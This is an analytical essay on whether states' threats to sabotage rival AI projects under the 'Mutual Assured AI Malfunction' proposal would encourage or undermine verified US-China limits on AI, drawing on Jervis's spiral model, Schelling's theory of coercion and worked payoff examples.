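# Whether threats of sabotage against AI projects poison prospects for negotiated limits

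## What is being threatened, and what would be negotiated?

A sabotage threat is an explicit or implied warning that a state will disrupt a rival's AI project, by covert, cyber or military means, if the project goes too far. The best-known argument for such threats comes from a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* said that great powers would disable a rival's project rather than let the rival alone build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

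Strategists who support threats of sabotage against AI projects expect them to push the United States and China toward verified agreements on AI, while critics expect them to make those agreements unattainable.

### The MAIM proposal

The case for MAIM starts from the possibility that AI progress will suddenly accelerate. AI already helps engineers build AI, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think today's coding agents may mark the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle. If AI systems did all of the research themselves, a lead of a few months might widen into a gap that no rival could close. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, call this an "intelligence recursion" and say that most of the leading AI companies are planning for one. A government that alone controlled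 the resulting AI might design weapons nobody else could match, or find a way around other countries' nuclear arsenals. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival whether it succeeded or failed, because they could not rely on a promise of good behavior and would also be in danger if the government lost control of its system.

Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to picture a state attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might do so again if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States got to superintelligence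 alone. Given that, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is about 25 percent, though these figures are one analyst's judgments.

MAIM's supporters envision responses that escalate from espionage to covert disruption, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and, finally, wider hostilities. Gradual escalation gives the targeted state several chances to stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that physical strikes are meant as a last resort under MAIM, but warn that they would be the only option left if AI projects became hard to disrupt by other means.

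Despite its name, MAIM is quite unlike nuclear deterrence, because a state acts beforehand instead of retaliating after an attack, as it would under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves liken the idea to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, a strategist at the research organization RAND, argues that this reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first.

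Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, could not tell whether MAIM is a forecast of how states will behave or a policy they should adopt. A defender who replied beneath the essay conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer, then endorsed both readings, saying that AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage and that states should work to keep them so. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for TIME by MAIM's proposers, also combines the two. It predicts that MAIM will become the default, then tells the United States what it "must make clear" to rivals. The distinction matters because a government has to ask whether to make threats at all if they are optional, whereas if they are coming anyway, the practical problem is how to manage them.

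Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, have developed a more general version. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls it the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario. Its stability depends on how well states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects, and on the "breakout time," which is how long a state would need to advance in secret from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Rivals must be able to detect a breakout and respond before that time runs out. Barnett and Scher think AI progress could stall in this scenario without any cooperation, because each government held back its own developers for fear of attack. Deterrence would then have succeeded, but it would not show whether threats lead to agreements, since no agreement would have been made.

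MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. A rival must be unable to take the dangerous step without crossing a red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to costs and benefits. The paper finds that MAIM falls short in several ways. AI research is automated gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act, and sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it.

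Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of attack to win inspections. MIRI also finds this circular, because a state cannot enforce a red line without inspections to detect when it is crossed. To get those inspections, the state might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which MIRI compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines can start out vague and become clearer through dialogue, and that deterrence can work without precise ones, as they think it has against cyberattacks on the American power grid. MIRI proposes drawing the lines much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the accumulation of computing power, which outsiders can observe. It also sees promise in combining threats with inducements and credible assurances about sharing AI's benefits.

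### Deterrence, compellence and assurance

Suppose a man hears that his neighbor plans to build a wall across the lane they share, and tells her he will sue if she starts. That is deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action. She can comply by doing nothing, and no one has to find out whether she intended to build.

Now suppose the wall is half built and he threatens to sue unless she takes it down. This is compellence, a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. To comply, she would have to publicly send the builders home and lose the money she has spent. In either case, he must also assure her that he will leave her alone if she complies, because she has little reason to comply if she expects him to sue regardless.

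AI development is much like the half-built wall. Companies are already training the models and filling the data centers, and, as MIRI observes, a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. A warning against switching on fully automated research is still mostly deterrence, because it concerns a step the targeted state has not yet taken. A demand to admit inspectors, shut down a data center or delete a model is compellence. Most serious limits on AI would involve both.

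This creates a trade-off for MIRI's remedy. Chip plants and giant data centers are easier to monitor than research methods, but they already exist. The earlier the red line, the more likely the targeted state has already crossed it and would have to retreat in public.

Complying can also hurt a state about as much as being punished. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state which halts its AI program loses the program, just as it would in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against a determined rival, because they would steer it toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. That may be so, but slowing a rival down is different from getting it to sign an agreement. A state that expects to lose its program either way has little reason to sign unless it is assured of something in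 return, such as safety from further attack and a matching halt by the other side. Delaney thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. He is less hopeful about American promises, since it is hard to see what could bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage.

### The limits under discussion

"Negotiated limits" can mean anything from informal pledges to treaties with inspection. Barnett and Scher raise most of the possibilities below, which are listed roughly from least to most demanding.

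| Type of limit | What the states would agree to do | What it would cost an existing project |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Keep an emergency channel open between officials | Almost nothing |
| Shared red lines | Name the AI capabilities or activities that each regards as dangerous | Nothing until the project nears a line |
| Nonproliferation | Keep dangerous models and key secrets away from terrorists and other third parties | Tighter security and fewer open releases |
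| Chip tracking and a ban on hidden sites | Disclose where advanced chips are, and build no data centers in bunkers or submarines | Secrecy |
| Threshold on automated AI research | Keep AI-run research below an agreed level and admit inspectors to check | Speed at the frontier, plus foreign access |
| Rollback | Dismantle data centers or chip plants, or return to weaker models | Assets already paid for |
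| Halt | Stop frontier development worldwide until it can resume safely | The project itself |

Some of these limits have precedents. Barnett and Scher cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed existing ships, and the Treaty on Open Skies, which let states fly reconnaissance over each other's territory. They admit that AI poses harder problems, such as verifying that a country has deleted a model. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement to punish cheating by more than the cheater gained. Such an agreement could supplement any of these limits.

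A threat may affect some rows of the table differently from others. Fear might lead two governments to set up a hotline but also to refuse to reveal where their chips are. Observers could then reach opposite verdicts on the same events, depending on whether they count the hotline as a success or count only inspections.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of MAIM argue that threatening sabotage makes negotiated limits more likely; Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation." Critics argue that it makes them less likely, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Both are causal claims, which compare a world with the threat to an otherwise similar one without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an inspected limit within ten years is 10 percent without threats and 20 percent with them. The threats would double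 the chance, but talks would still probably fail, and an observer who saw only the failure might blame the threats.

Much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions about what the "world without it" looks like. The simplest alternative is no threat at all, with each state continuing to build AI and perhaps protecting itself against whatever the other does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something close to this, a plan to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress.

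Reassurance means showing peaceful intent with no threat attached, whereas an assurance is part of a threat. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He doubts that pledges would be enough between governments that trust each other so little, so his full strategy adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and the ability to retaliate after an attack. Any success it had therefore could not be credited to reassurance alone.

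A threat paired with an offer is different again, because the threatening state says both what it will do if the rival continues and what the rival gains by stopping, such as a mutual slowdown or a share in AI's benefits. If the two together led to a treaty, the offer might be the reason. Finding out what the threat contributed would require comparing the package with the same offer made on its own.

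Actual sabotage differs from a threat because it gives the targeted state a loss to avenge as well as a warning to weigh. The two can overlap, since Hendrycks and Khoja would let small early acts of disruption serve as messages when talking fails. Even so, evidence about how states respond to attacks should not replace evidence about how they respond to warnings.

The two camps tend to judge threats against different baselines. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that states will sabotage one another in any case, and present MAIM as a way to bring order to a "default regime of unstructured preemption." Mazarr sees no such default and compares threats with mutual restraint. Both could be right if clear threats are better for diplomacy than surprise attacks but worse than credible pledges of restraint. The camps disagree partly about whether states can make such pledges.

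It also matters who makes the threat. Most of the material in this debate comes from think tanks and researchers, who cannot order an attack. In April 2025 MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls, and Mazarr has since written that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in MAIM's terms yet. Officials in Beijing might still read an essay with Schmidt's name on it as a hint of American intentions, but their reaction would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a warning from the White House.

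A government's threat can be public, private or tacit. Public threats make it harder for both sides to back down, because voters and rivals are watching. Delaney expects that American hawks might portray giving in to China as weakness, but notes that Washington could slow down and cite its own safety worries instead. That excuse is far easier to use if the warning was private. A tacit threat may involve no message. Hendrycks and Khoja regard spying on rival AI projects and preparing to disrupt them as routine work for intelligence agencies and cyber commands, and a state that discovers such preparations may well feel threatened. But it will not have heard any terms, so it cannot know what it would have to do to avoid sabotage.

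## Why might a threat make a rival more hostile?

A government that discovers a rival's preparations to disrupt its AI projects has to guess why. The rival may fear what those projects could produce, or it may want to keep the most powerful technology for itself, and its preparations would look much the same either way. Critics of MAIM expect the targeted government to assume the worse motive and become harder to negotiate with. Their argument draws on a theory of arms races from the 1970s, which later scholars qualified and put into mathematical form.

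### The spiral model

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A homeowner can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but governments seldom have such harmless options. One example in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is the British navy before World War I. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. British ministers saw how a German fleet would endanger Britain but often overlooked how their own fleet endangered Germany. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, which the NonZero Newsletter quotes, Jervis wrote that states seeking to defend themselves "get too much and too little." They get too much because they can now also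 attack, and too little because their neighbors arm in response.

Jervis thought two linked failures of empathy often keep two states that both want to be left alone from noticing this and stopping. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful assume the rival knows this too. They then see no innocent reason for the rival to object or arm itself, so they take its objections as proof of ambition. Jervis found an example in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO, where two speakers implied that any Soviet protest would confirm Soviet guilt. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said any nation that claimed to be the treaty's target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to worry about.

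The spiral model extends this into a cycle. Suppose one state fears that a rival's AI project will leave it defenseless, and warns that it will disrupt the project. The rival's leaders think they are building AI for medicine, economic growth and their own defense. They see no honest reason for the warning, so they conclude that the threatening state wants to keep them weak. They tighten security, move equipment and prepare to disrupt the other side's projects in return. The threatening state, which regards its warning as purely defensive, suspects that the rival is hiding something and issues a harsher warning. Relations become much worse, although neither government wanted to dominate the other.

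*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout on Jervis's book, lists other reasons why governments misjudge the effect of their threats. Patriotic schoolbooks leave people unaware of the harm their country has done to others, so foreign grievances look like malice. Leaders also overestimate how often other states give in when threatened. Both errors encourage a government to respond to resistance with more pressure, because it assumes the first threat was too weak.

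Jervis also argued that coercion is especially likely to backfire when a breakdown in cooperation is not the worst outcome for the rival. The rival can then refuse, and over time it will probably become convinced that the threatening state is aggressive. This may well be true of sabotage threats, since halting a program can hurt a state about as much as an attack on it. If the other side secretly carries on, the state that halted is worse off than if both had lost their programs. If the rival refused for these reasons, the threatening state would have gained little and made itself look dangerous.

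### When firmness works better

Jervis did not think that every rival acts out of fear. Under the deterrence model, conflict arises when ambitious states see weakness, and firm threats restrain them. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate, partly because of what they believed about the origins of World War I. Jervis wrote that their policy, which might have suited a peaceful Germany, helped destroy Europe.

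A government therefore has to work out which kind of rival it faces. The MIT handout recommends asking whether the rival is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. A state that knows it is trying to take more than it has will see a concession as weakness, whereas one that believes it has been wronged will resent firmness. The handout also recommends asking whether winning the dispute would help the rival take more later. This consideration favors MAIM's supporters, because a large lead in AI could be the clearest example of such an asset, and letting a rival have it would be risky even if the rival's present aims were modest.

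In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), the political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that the two models leave out some kinds of rival. He called a state "greedy" if it wants to expand for reasons other than safety, and considered separately whether it feels insecure. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy, feels secure and understands that the state opposing it is peaceful. In the spiral model, the rival is insecure but not greedy. A state can also be both greedy and insecure, and Glaser thought this was the most important type the models overlook. Threats may deter such a state from expanding but also make it feel less secure.

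This mixed type may be the most realistic one for AI. If whoever builds superintelligence alone can dominate everyone else, then every serious competitor has something to gain from winning and much to fear from losing. In *Fear Factor*, a later essay about China and Russia, Glaser (2024) notes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is a harder problem. American officials who are sure that Beijing wants to dominate AI would still have to ask whether it is also afraid.

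In his article, Glaser noted that insecure states become less willing to compromise in political disputes, act more confrontationally in crises and have more reason to strike early, which is close to what MAIM's critics predict. But he added that a state engaged in compellence might deliberately make its rival less secure and then promise relief in return for compliance. MAIM's route from threats to inspections follows the same logic, and it depends on whether the rival believes the promise.

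### How much should a threat change a rival's mind?

Jervis put much of the blame on misperception, but suspicion can also grow between governments that reason well. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) analyzed an arms race between two rational states, each unsure whether the other is greedy or merely wants security, and what the other believes about it. He showed that a buildup by one should make the other more afraid, because it is some evidence of greed. In later work he defined trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state that wants security will cooperate once this belief is strong enough.

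The same reasoning applies to sabotage threats, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the targeted state initially sees a 30 percent chance that its rival is aggressive. It thinks that aggressive states make such threats 90 percent of the time and safety-seeking states 50 percent of the time. Out of 100 possible rivals, 30 are aggressive, and 27 of those would threaten. The other 70 want safety, and 35 of those would threaten. In total, 62 rivals would threaten, and 27 of them are aggressive, so after a threat the targeted state should raise its estimate from 30 percent to about 44 percent.

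Now suppose its leaders think their own project looks harmless. They would expect a safety-seeking rival to threaten it only 10 percent of the time, which is 7 rivals instead of 35. The same threat now raises their suspicion to 27 in 34, or about 79 percent, even though they began with the same level of distrust. The difference arises because the leaders assume that their good intentions are obvious, as Jervis said leaders tend to.

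The table repeats the calculation and adds what the targeted state should conclude if its rival could have made a threat but didn't. In the last row, the targeted state expects almost any frightened government to make threats.

| How often the targeted state expects a safety-seeking rival to threaten | Suspicion after a threat | Suspicion if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 79 percent | 5 percent |
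| 50 percent | 44 percent | 8 percent |
| 85 percent | 31 percent | 22 percent |

Whether the extra suspicion ruins a negotiation depends on how much the targeted state would lose if it signed and its rival cheated. If being cheated would hurt it twice as much as honest cooperation would help it, signing makes sense as long as its suspicion is below one in three. It would have signed at 30 percent, and it would still sign after a threat in the last row, but not after a threat in the other two. If being cheated would hurt it ten times as much, which is closer to how MAIM's supporters describe superintelligence, suspicion has to fall below about 9 percent. The state would then refuse with or without a threat, unless its rival's restraint had first lowered its suspicion. An observer who saw it refuse both before and after a threat might conclude that the threat did no harm, and overlook the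 trust that restraint could have built.

The calculation covers only what the targeted state learns about its rival's character from a threat. A threat also worsens the consequences of refusing a deal, which may push the targeted state toward one even as its trust falls.

Similar arithmetic applies to the threatening state as it watches its rival respond. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its projects against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency and talks, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." If the threatening state also starts with a 30 percent suspicion that its rival is aggressive, and expects 90 percent of aggressive states but only 10 percent of peaceful ones to harden their projects, seeing the rival do so raises its suspicion to 79 percent too. But peaceful states also protect themselves when threatened with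 attack. If 80 percent of them would harden their projects, its suspicion should rise only to about 33 percent. Refusing all talks is stronger evidence of aggression than hardening alone, so Hendrycks and Khoja's inference has some basis. But it leaves out the possibility that the rival is reacting to the threat, which is the omission Jervis saw in Acheson's testimony.

Kydd later argued that when suspicion grows between rational states, it is usually because one of them really is expansionist rather than misunderstood, and he read the start of the Cold War that way. Offensive realists are more pessimistic and hold that states have to assume the worst about each other's intentions, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain in presenting a laboratory test of Kydd's model. If Washington and Beijing already do so, they have little trust left for a threat to destroy.

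### Restraint as an alternative

The best-known application of these ideas to MAIM comes from RAND, where Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that governments would struggle to tell when a rival's AI had become dangerous. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. Weak evidence makes spirals more likely, because governments that cannot see what a rival is doing fall back on what they already suspect.

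The mutual pledges of restraint that Mazarr later proposed are part of a broader plan he calls "Resilient Equilibrium." The plan would add cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI-based capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. The plan's main element is resilience, which means each country would disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society to withstand AI-enabled attacks.

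Jervis had made a similar case for resilience, arguing that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does and has less need to threaten anyone. He recalled that some American analysts around 1960 thought both superpowers would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, even though this would weaken America's ability to coerce it.

Resilience of this kind is more plausible if AI advances gradually. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be stronger in some fields than in others, so that no country gets a sudden and total advantage. In Kydd's model, two states that only want security can end up at war only if striking first gives an advantage. If Mazarr is right about the pace, the advantage of striking first is small and the spiral is fairly mild, with or without threats. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that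 automated research could produce a decisive lead, sabotage threats seem more necessary, but fear would also be much more intense and the threats more likely to set off a spiral.

Kydd's work also suggests why pledges of restraint may not persuade anyone. An aggressive state would gladly make a promise that requires no sacrifice, so other states can't use the promise to judge its intentions. To be convincing, a gesture has to carry enough military risk to deter an aggressor from making it, but not so much that a peaceful state would also refuse. A pledge not to sabotage a rival's AI probably carries too little risk, because a government can break it in secret.

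A state could reassure a rival more convincingly by leaving its own AI projects open to attack, since fear of punishment would give it a reason to behave. Karl Mueller considers this option in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It would work only if the rival believed that it could do enough damage to matter. That would be hard to arrange in the United States, where private companies own most of the AI infrastructure and much of it is redundant. Mueller also points out that leaving projects vulnerable would weaken the protection that deters an attack.

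He thinks most ways of protecting an AI industry threaten nobody, because they provide little offensive power. But carrying out a threat of punishment requires forces that can attack effectively, and those forces may themselves create a security dilemma.

Protecting a data center is not harmless, however, if the data center might produce a decisive weapon, which is why MAIM's supporters want AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr's plan has a related weakness. He would have the United States conceal parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other, and ignorance is one of the dangers he and his colleagues had warned about.

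### Does the tension come from the race?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers present in any race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence about a rival's progress, sudden breakthroughs and the temptation to strike early would exist even if nobody had proposed threatening sabotage. They also reject RAND's description of such threats as "unilateral and coercive," saying it "mistakes self-defense for aggression." They see the threat as an attempt to preserve a balance of power against a rival's coercive bid for total dominance.

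Much of this reply is persuasive. A state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power will be afraid whatever anyone says about sabotage, and its spies will misread ambiguous evidence with or without a declared doctrine. The reply also matters for belief updating, because if any government would threaten sabotage when it feared for its survival, a rival learns very little about a government from its threat. The last row of the table shows this case, in which suspicion rises by only one point.

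But the targeted state has to see things the same way. A government that thinks its AI research is ordinary and peaceful belongs in the first row, and it will not move to the last one just because its rival calls the threat defensive, as Acheson called NATO. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If they are right, sabotage threats will damage trust most if they are made before that understanding is widespread.

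Even if the race causes most of the hostility between two countries, a threat could add enough to end their talks, so blaming the race does not show that threats are harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that MAIM comes with remedies, including mutual inspection and dialogue about red lines. Jervis also favored inspection, which he thought could ease the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. He recommended splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. But governments could adopt any of these measures without threatening sabotage, so the remedies do not show that the threat itself is safe.

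The reply also assumes that superintelligence would be decisive, but James Fearon, in the same volume as Mueller, argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear power that had deployed its forces well. If he is right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and governments would have less reason for extreme measures. Mueller responds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential to a nervous rival.

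A government that threatens to sabotage a nuclear-armed state's data centers signals that it believes whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not yet believe this, and see AI as a gradual contest in which putting the technology to use matters as much as having the best model. An American threat could persuade them that they have been too relaxed and need to hurry.

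## Why might a threat bring a rival to the table?

A sabotage threat may lead a government to speed up its AI project, but it also makes speeding up less likely to succeed. Whether the government signs an agreement depends partly on what it expects to get without one, and it can expect less if a rival is able to wreck its project. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic for nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and the argument that MAIM could lead to negotiated limits depends on it.

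### The power to hurt

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. An army uses brute force when it storms a town and coercion when it frightens the town into surrendering, and coercion works best if the army never has to fire. In one of his examples, from unarmed combat, a blow can knock a man out, but a captor who wants him to walk to jail needs a hold that hurts only while he resists.

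Sabotage might disable a data center, but it cannot by itself make a government disclose where its chips are or let inspectors in. Only the government can do those things, and fear of sabotage might give it a reason to.

Schelling wrote that a bargain is possible only if the target would lose less by obeying than by suffering the threatened harm. The coercer must also gain much more from obedience than from doing the harm. Kidnappers usually meet this second condition, since a dead hostage earns no ransom. A state that threatens a rival's AI project may not, because a successful attack would put that state further ahead. The rival may therefore suspect that an attack is coming even if it obeys.

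Schelling thought enemies could make a deal without first trusting each other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, he pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass. He and Morton Halperin developed the idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which treats arms control as cooperation between potential enemies who recognize a common interest.

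His modern example was nuclear testing. When he wrote the essay, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped testing for some time, with no treaty and no right of inspection. He thought each held back partly because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and he called this expectation the main sanction behind any arms agreement. In this case it did not restrain the Soviet Union for long, and Soviet testing resumed in 1961.

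A threat to resume is much milder than a threat to sabotage, but it works only if the side that keeps its word has time to catch up with a rival that cheats. With AI, that depends on how suddenly the technology advances, which Mazarr and MAIM's supporters disagree about.

A state can also offer to give up some of its ability to sabotage a rival if the rival does the same. Schelling thought such a trade might be a good bargain for capabilities to launch a surprise attack. Washington and Beijing might likewise agree to stop probing each other's AI infrastructure. But a state can't enforce the limits with means of sabotage it has traded away, so it has to decide how much of that ability to give up.

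Enforcement matters because limits on AI would have to last for years. In *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the 1966 book, Schelling observed that when compliance takes time, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can renew. MAIM's supporters accept this, so they want AI projects to remain vulnerable after a deal. A targeted state that signed such a deal would remain exposed to attack indefinitely.

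Schelling also warned that pressure can make it more embarrassing to comply. The American bombing of North Vietnam may have increased Hanoi's desire to comply, but it also meant that any concession would look like surrender. He suggested that vague or private demands might be easier to satisfy.

### From sabotage to inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja apply this reasoning to AI when they call deterrence an organic pathway to cooperation. They expect wary governments to reject a voluntary halt unless those governments can detect cheating and stop it. A government able to sabotage a rival's project would already have the means to stop cheating before any treaty existed. The threat of sabotage could also push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone.

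They also argue that governments will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that maintaining a deterrence regime would provide one. Each side would want to know what the other was doing and to avoid an attack based on a mistake, so it might accept technology that confirms where chips are, or AI-assisted inspections of data centers. These could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

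A threat of sabotage could plausibly persuade a state to open its AI projects to inspection if they are well short of a red line, because inspectors could confirm that. A state close to the line would have reason to hide its projects. Inspections could also make sabotage easier by revealing where a country's data centers are. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to examine both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, with access to markets as one of the rewards for joining.

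*Against racing to AGI* makes a more cautious case for deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that threats could slow the most advanced projects, giving researchers more time to make AI safe and governments more time to negotiate. That time would be better used if states cooperated. They doubt the pause could be permanent, because chips and algorithms would keep improving until developers no longer needed giant data centers. They also warn that deterrence could undermine most cooperation if it caused too much hostility, and they leave open whether states should try it.

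Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper includes a series of payoff tables for two states that can race or hold back. In the first, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They then lower the payoffs for racing to allow for its dangers and for doubts about whether the winner could dominate, and raise the payoff for joint restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. In the final table, each state gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3.

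The result is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which a state does best by holding back if it expects the other to do so. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs matters. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive a trust dilemma from two beliefs that might motivate the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first. They argue that these beliefs also imply a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI.

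In a trust dilemma, a sabotage threat favors restraint by making racing alone less rewarding, but it can also weaken the trust that restraint depends on.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has to choose between racing and accepting limits. Racing gives it a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 but subtracts 20 from its payoff whether or not it wins, so racing is worth 50 minus 20, or 30, on average. Accepting the limits is worth 25, so the state races.

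Now a rival threatens sabotage, and the state sees a 40 percent chance that the rival will successfully attack its project. The state's chance of winning the prize falls from 50 to 30 percent, which lowers the value of racing to 10. The limits are still worth 25, so the state now prefers them to racing.

This assumes that the rival will leave the state alone if it complies. Suppose instead that the rival might attack anyway or keep demanding more, which would make compliance worth nothing. If the state sees a 50 percent chance of that, the limits are worth 12.5, which is still better than racing. If it sees more than a 60 percent chance, they are worth less than the 10 it would get from racing, so it races.

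The state may also be able to race in secret. Suppose hiding the project costs another 8 and cuts the risk of successful sabotage to 10 percent. The state then has a 45 percent chance of the prize, and after total costs of 28, secret racing is worth 17. Limits are worth 25 to a state that fully trusts its rival, so that state would still sign. But a state that sees more than a 32 percent chance of its rival cheating would now do better to race in secret.

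| Situation | Racing openly | Racing in secret | Limits | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 30 | Not needed | 25 | Race openly |
| Threat, no doubt about the rival's promise | 10 | 17 | 25 | Accept limits |
| Threat, 50 percent doubt, hiding impossible | 10 | Not available | 12.5 | Accept limits |
| Threat, 50 percent doubt, hiding possible | 10 | 17 | 12.5 | Race in secret |
| Threat, 70 percent doubt, hiding impossible | 10 | Not available | 7.5 | Race openly |

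The fourth row is the worst outcome for MAIM's supporters. The threat is strong enough to make open racing unattractive, but the rival hides its project instead of agreeing to limits. How often real governments would do this depends on how easily they can hide an AI project, which the example takes as given.

The result also depends on when the rival makes its threat. Suppose the state has already spent the 20 and cannot get it back. Carrying on is then worth 50 without a threat, and 30 with a 40 percent risk of sabotage. Because 30 is still more than 25, the state ignores a warning that would have stopped it earlier. Even if it fully trusted its rival, the risk would have to exceed 50 percent to change its mind. This version may be closer to the real situation, because companies have already spent heavily on data centers.

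An offer to share AI's benefits could achieve as much as the threat. If the threatening state shared enough to raise the value of limits to its rival from 25 to 31, the rival would prefer limits to open racing even without a threat of sabotage. If the state made both the offer and the threat, the rival would tolerate about 45 percent doubt before choosing to race in secret, compared with 32 percent under the threat alone.

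This leaves out the harm from a war that sabotage might start. Including it would make racing under threat look worse to the targeted state, but would also make the threat less believable, since the threatening state would suffer in the war too.

### The assurance dilemma

So far the example has treated the risk of sabotage and the doubt about the rival's promise as independent, but in practice raising the first may also raise the second. Suppose doubt stands at 50 percent and hiding is impossible, so that limits are worth 12.5 to the targeted state and racing is worth 10. The threatening state then improves its cyberweapons and moves forces closer, which raises the chance of successful sabotage from 40 to 50 percent and cuts the value of racing to 5. But the preparations look so much like a planned attack that doubt rises to 85 percent, which cuts the value of limits to 3.75. The targeted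 state therefore races, and the threatening state loses a deal it would have got with the weaker threat.

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls this the "assurance dilemma." In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his 2025 book *The Art of Coercion*, he argues that the steps a coercer takes to make its threats more credible and severe can undermine its promise to hold back if the target complies. Targets then feel "damned if they do and damned if they don't." Pauly tested the idea mainly on attempts to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons, and found that coercers more often had trouble getting targets to believe their promises than their threats.

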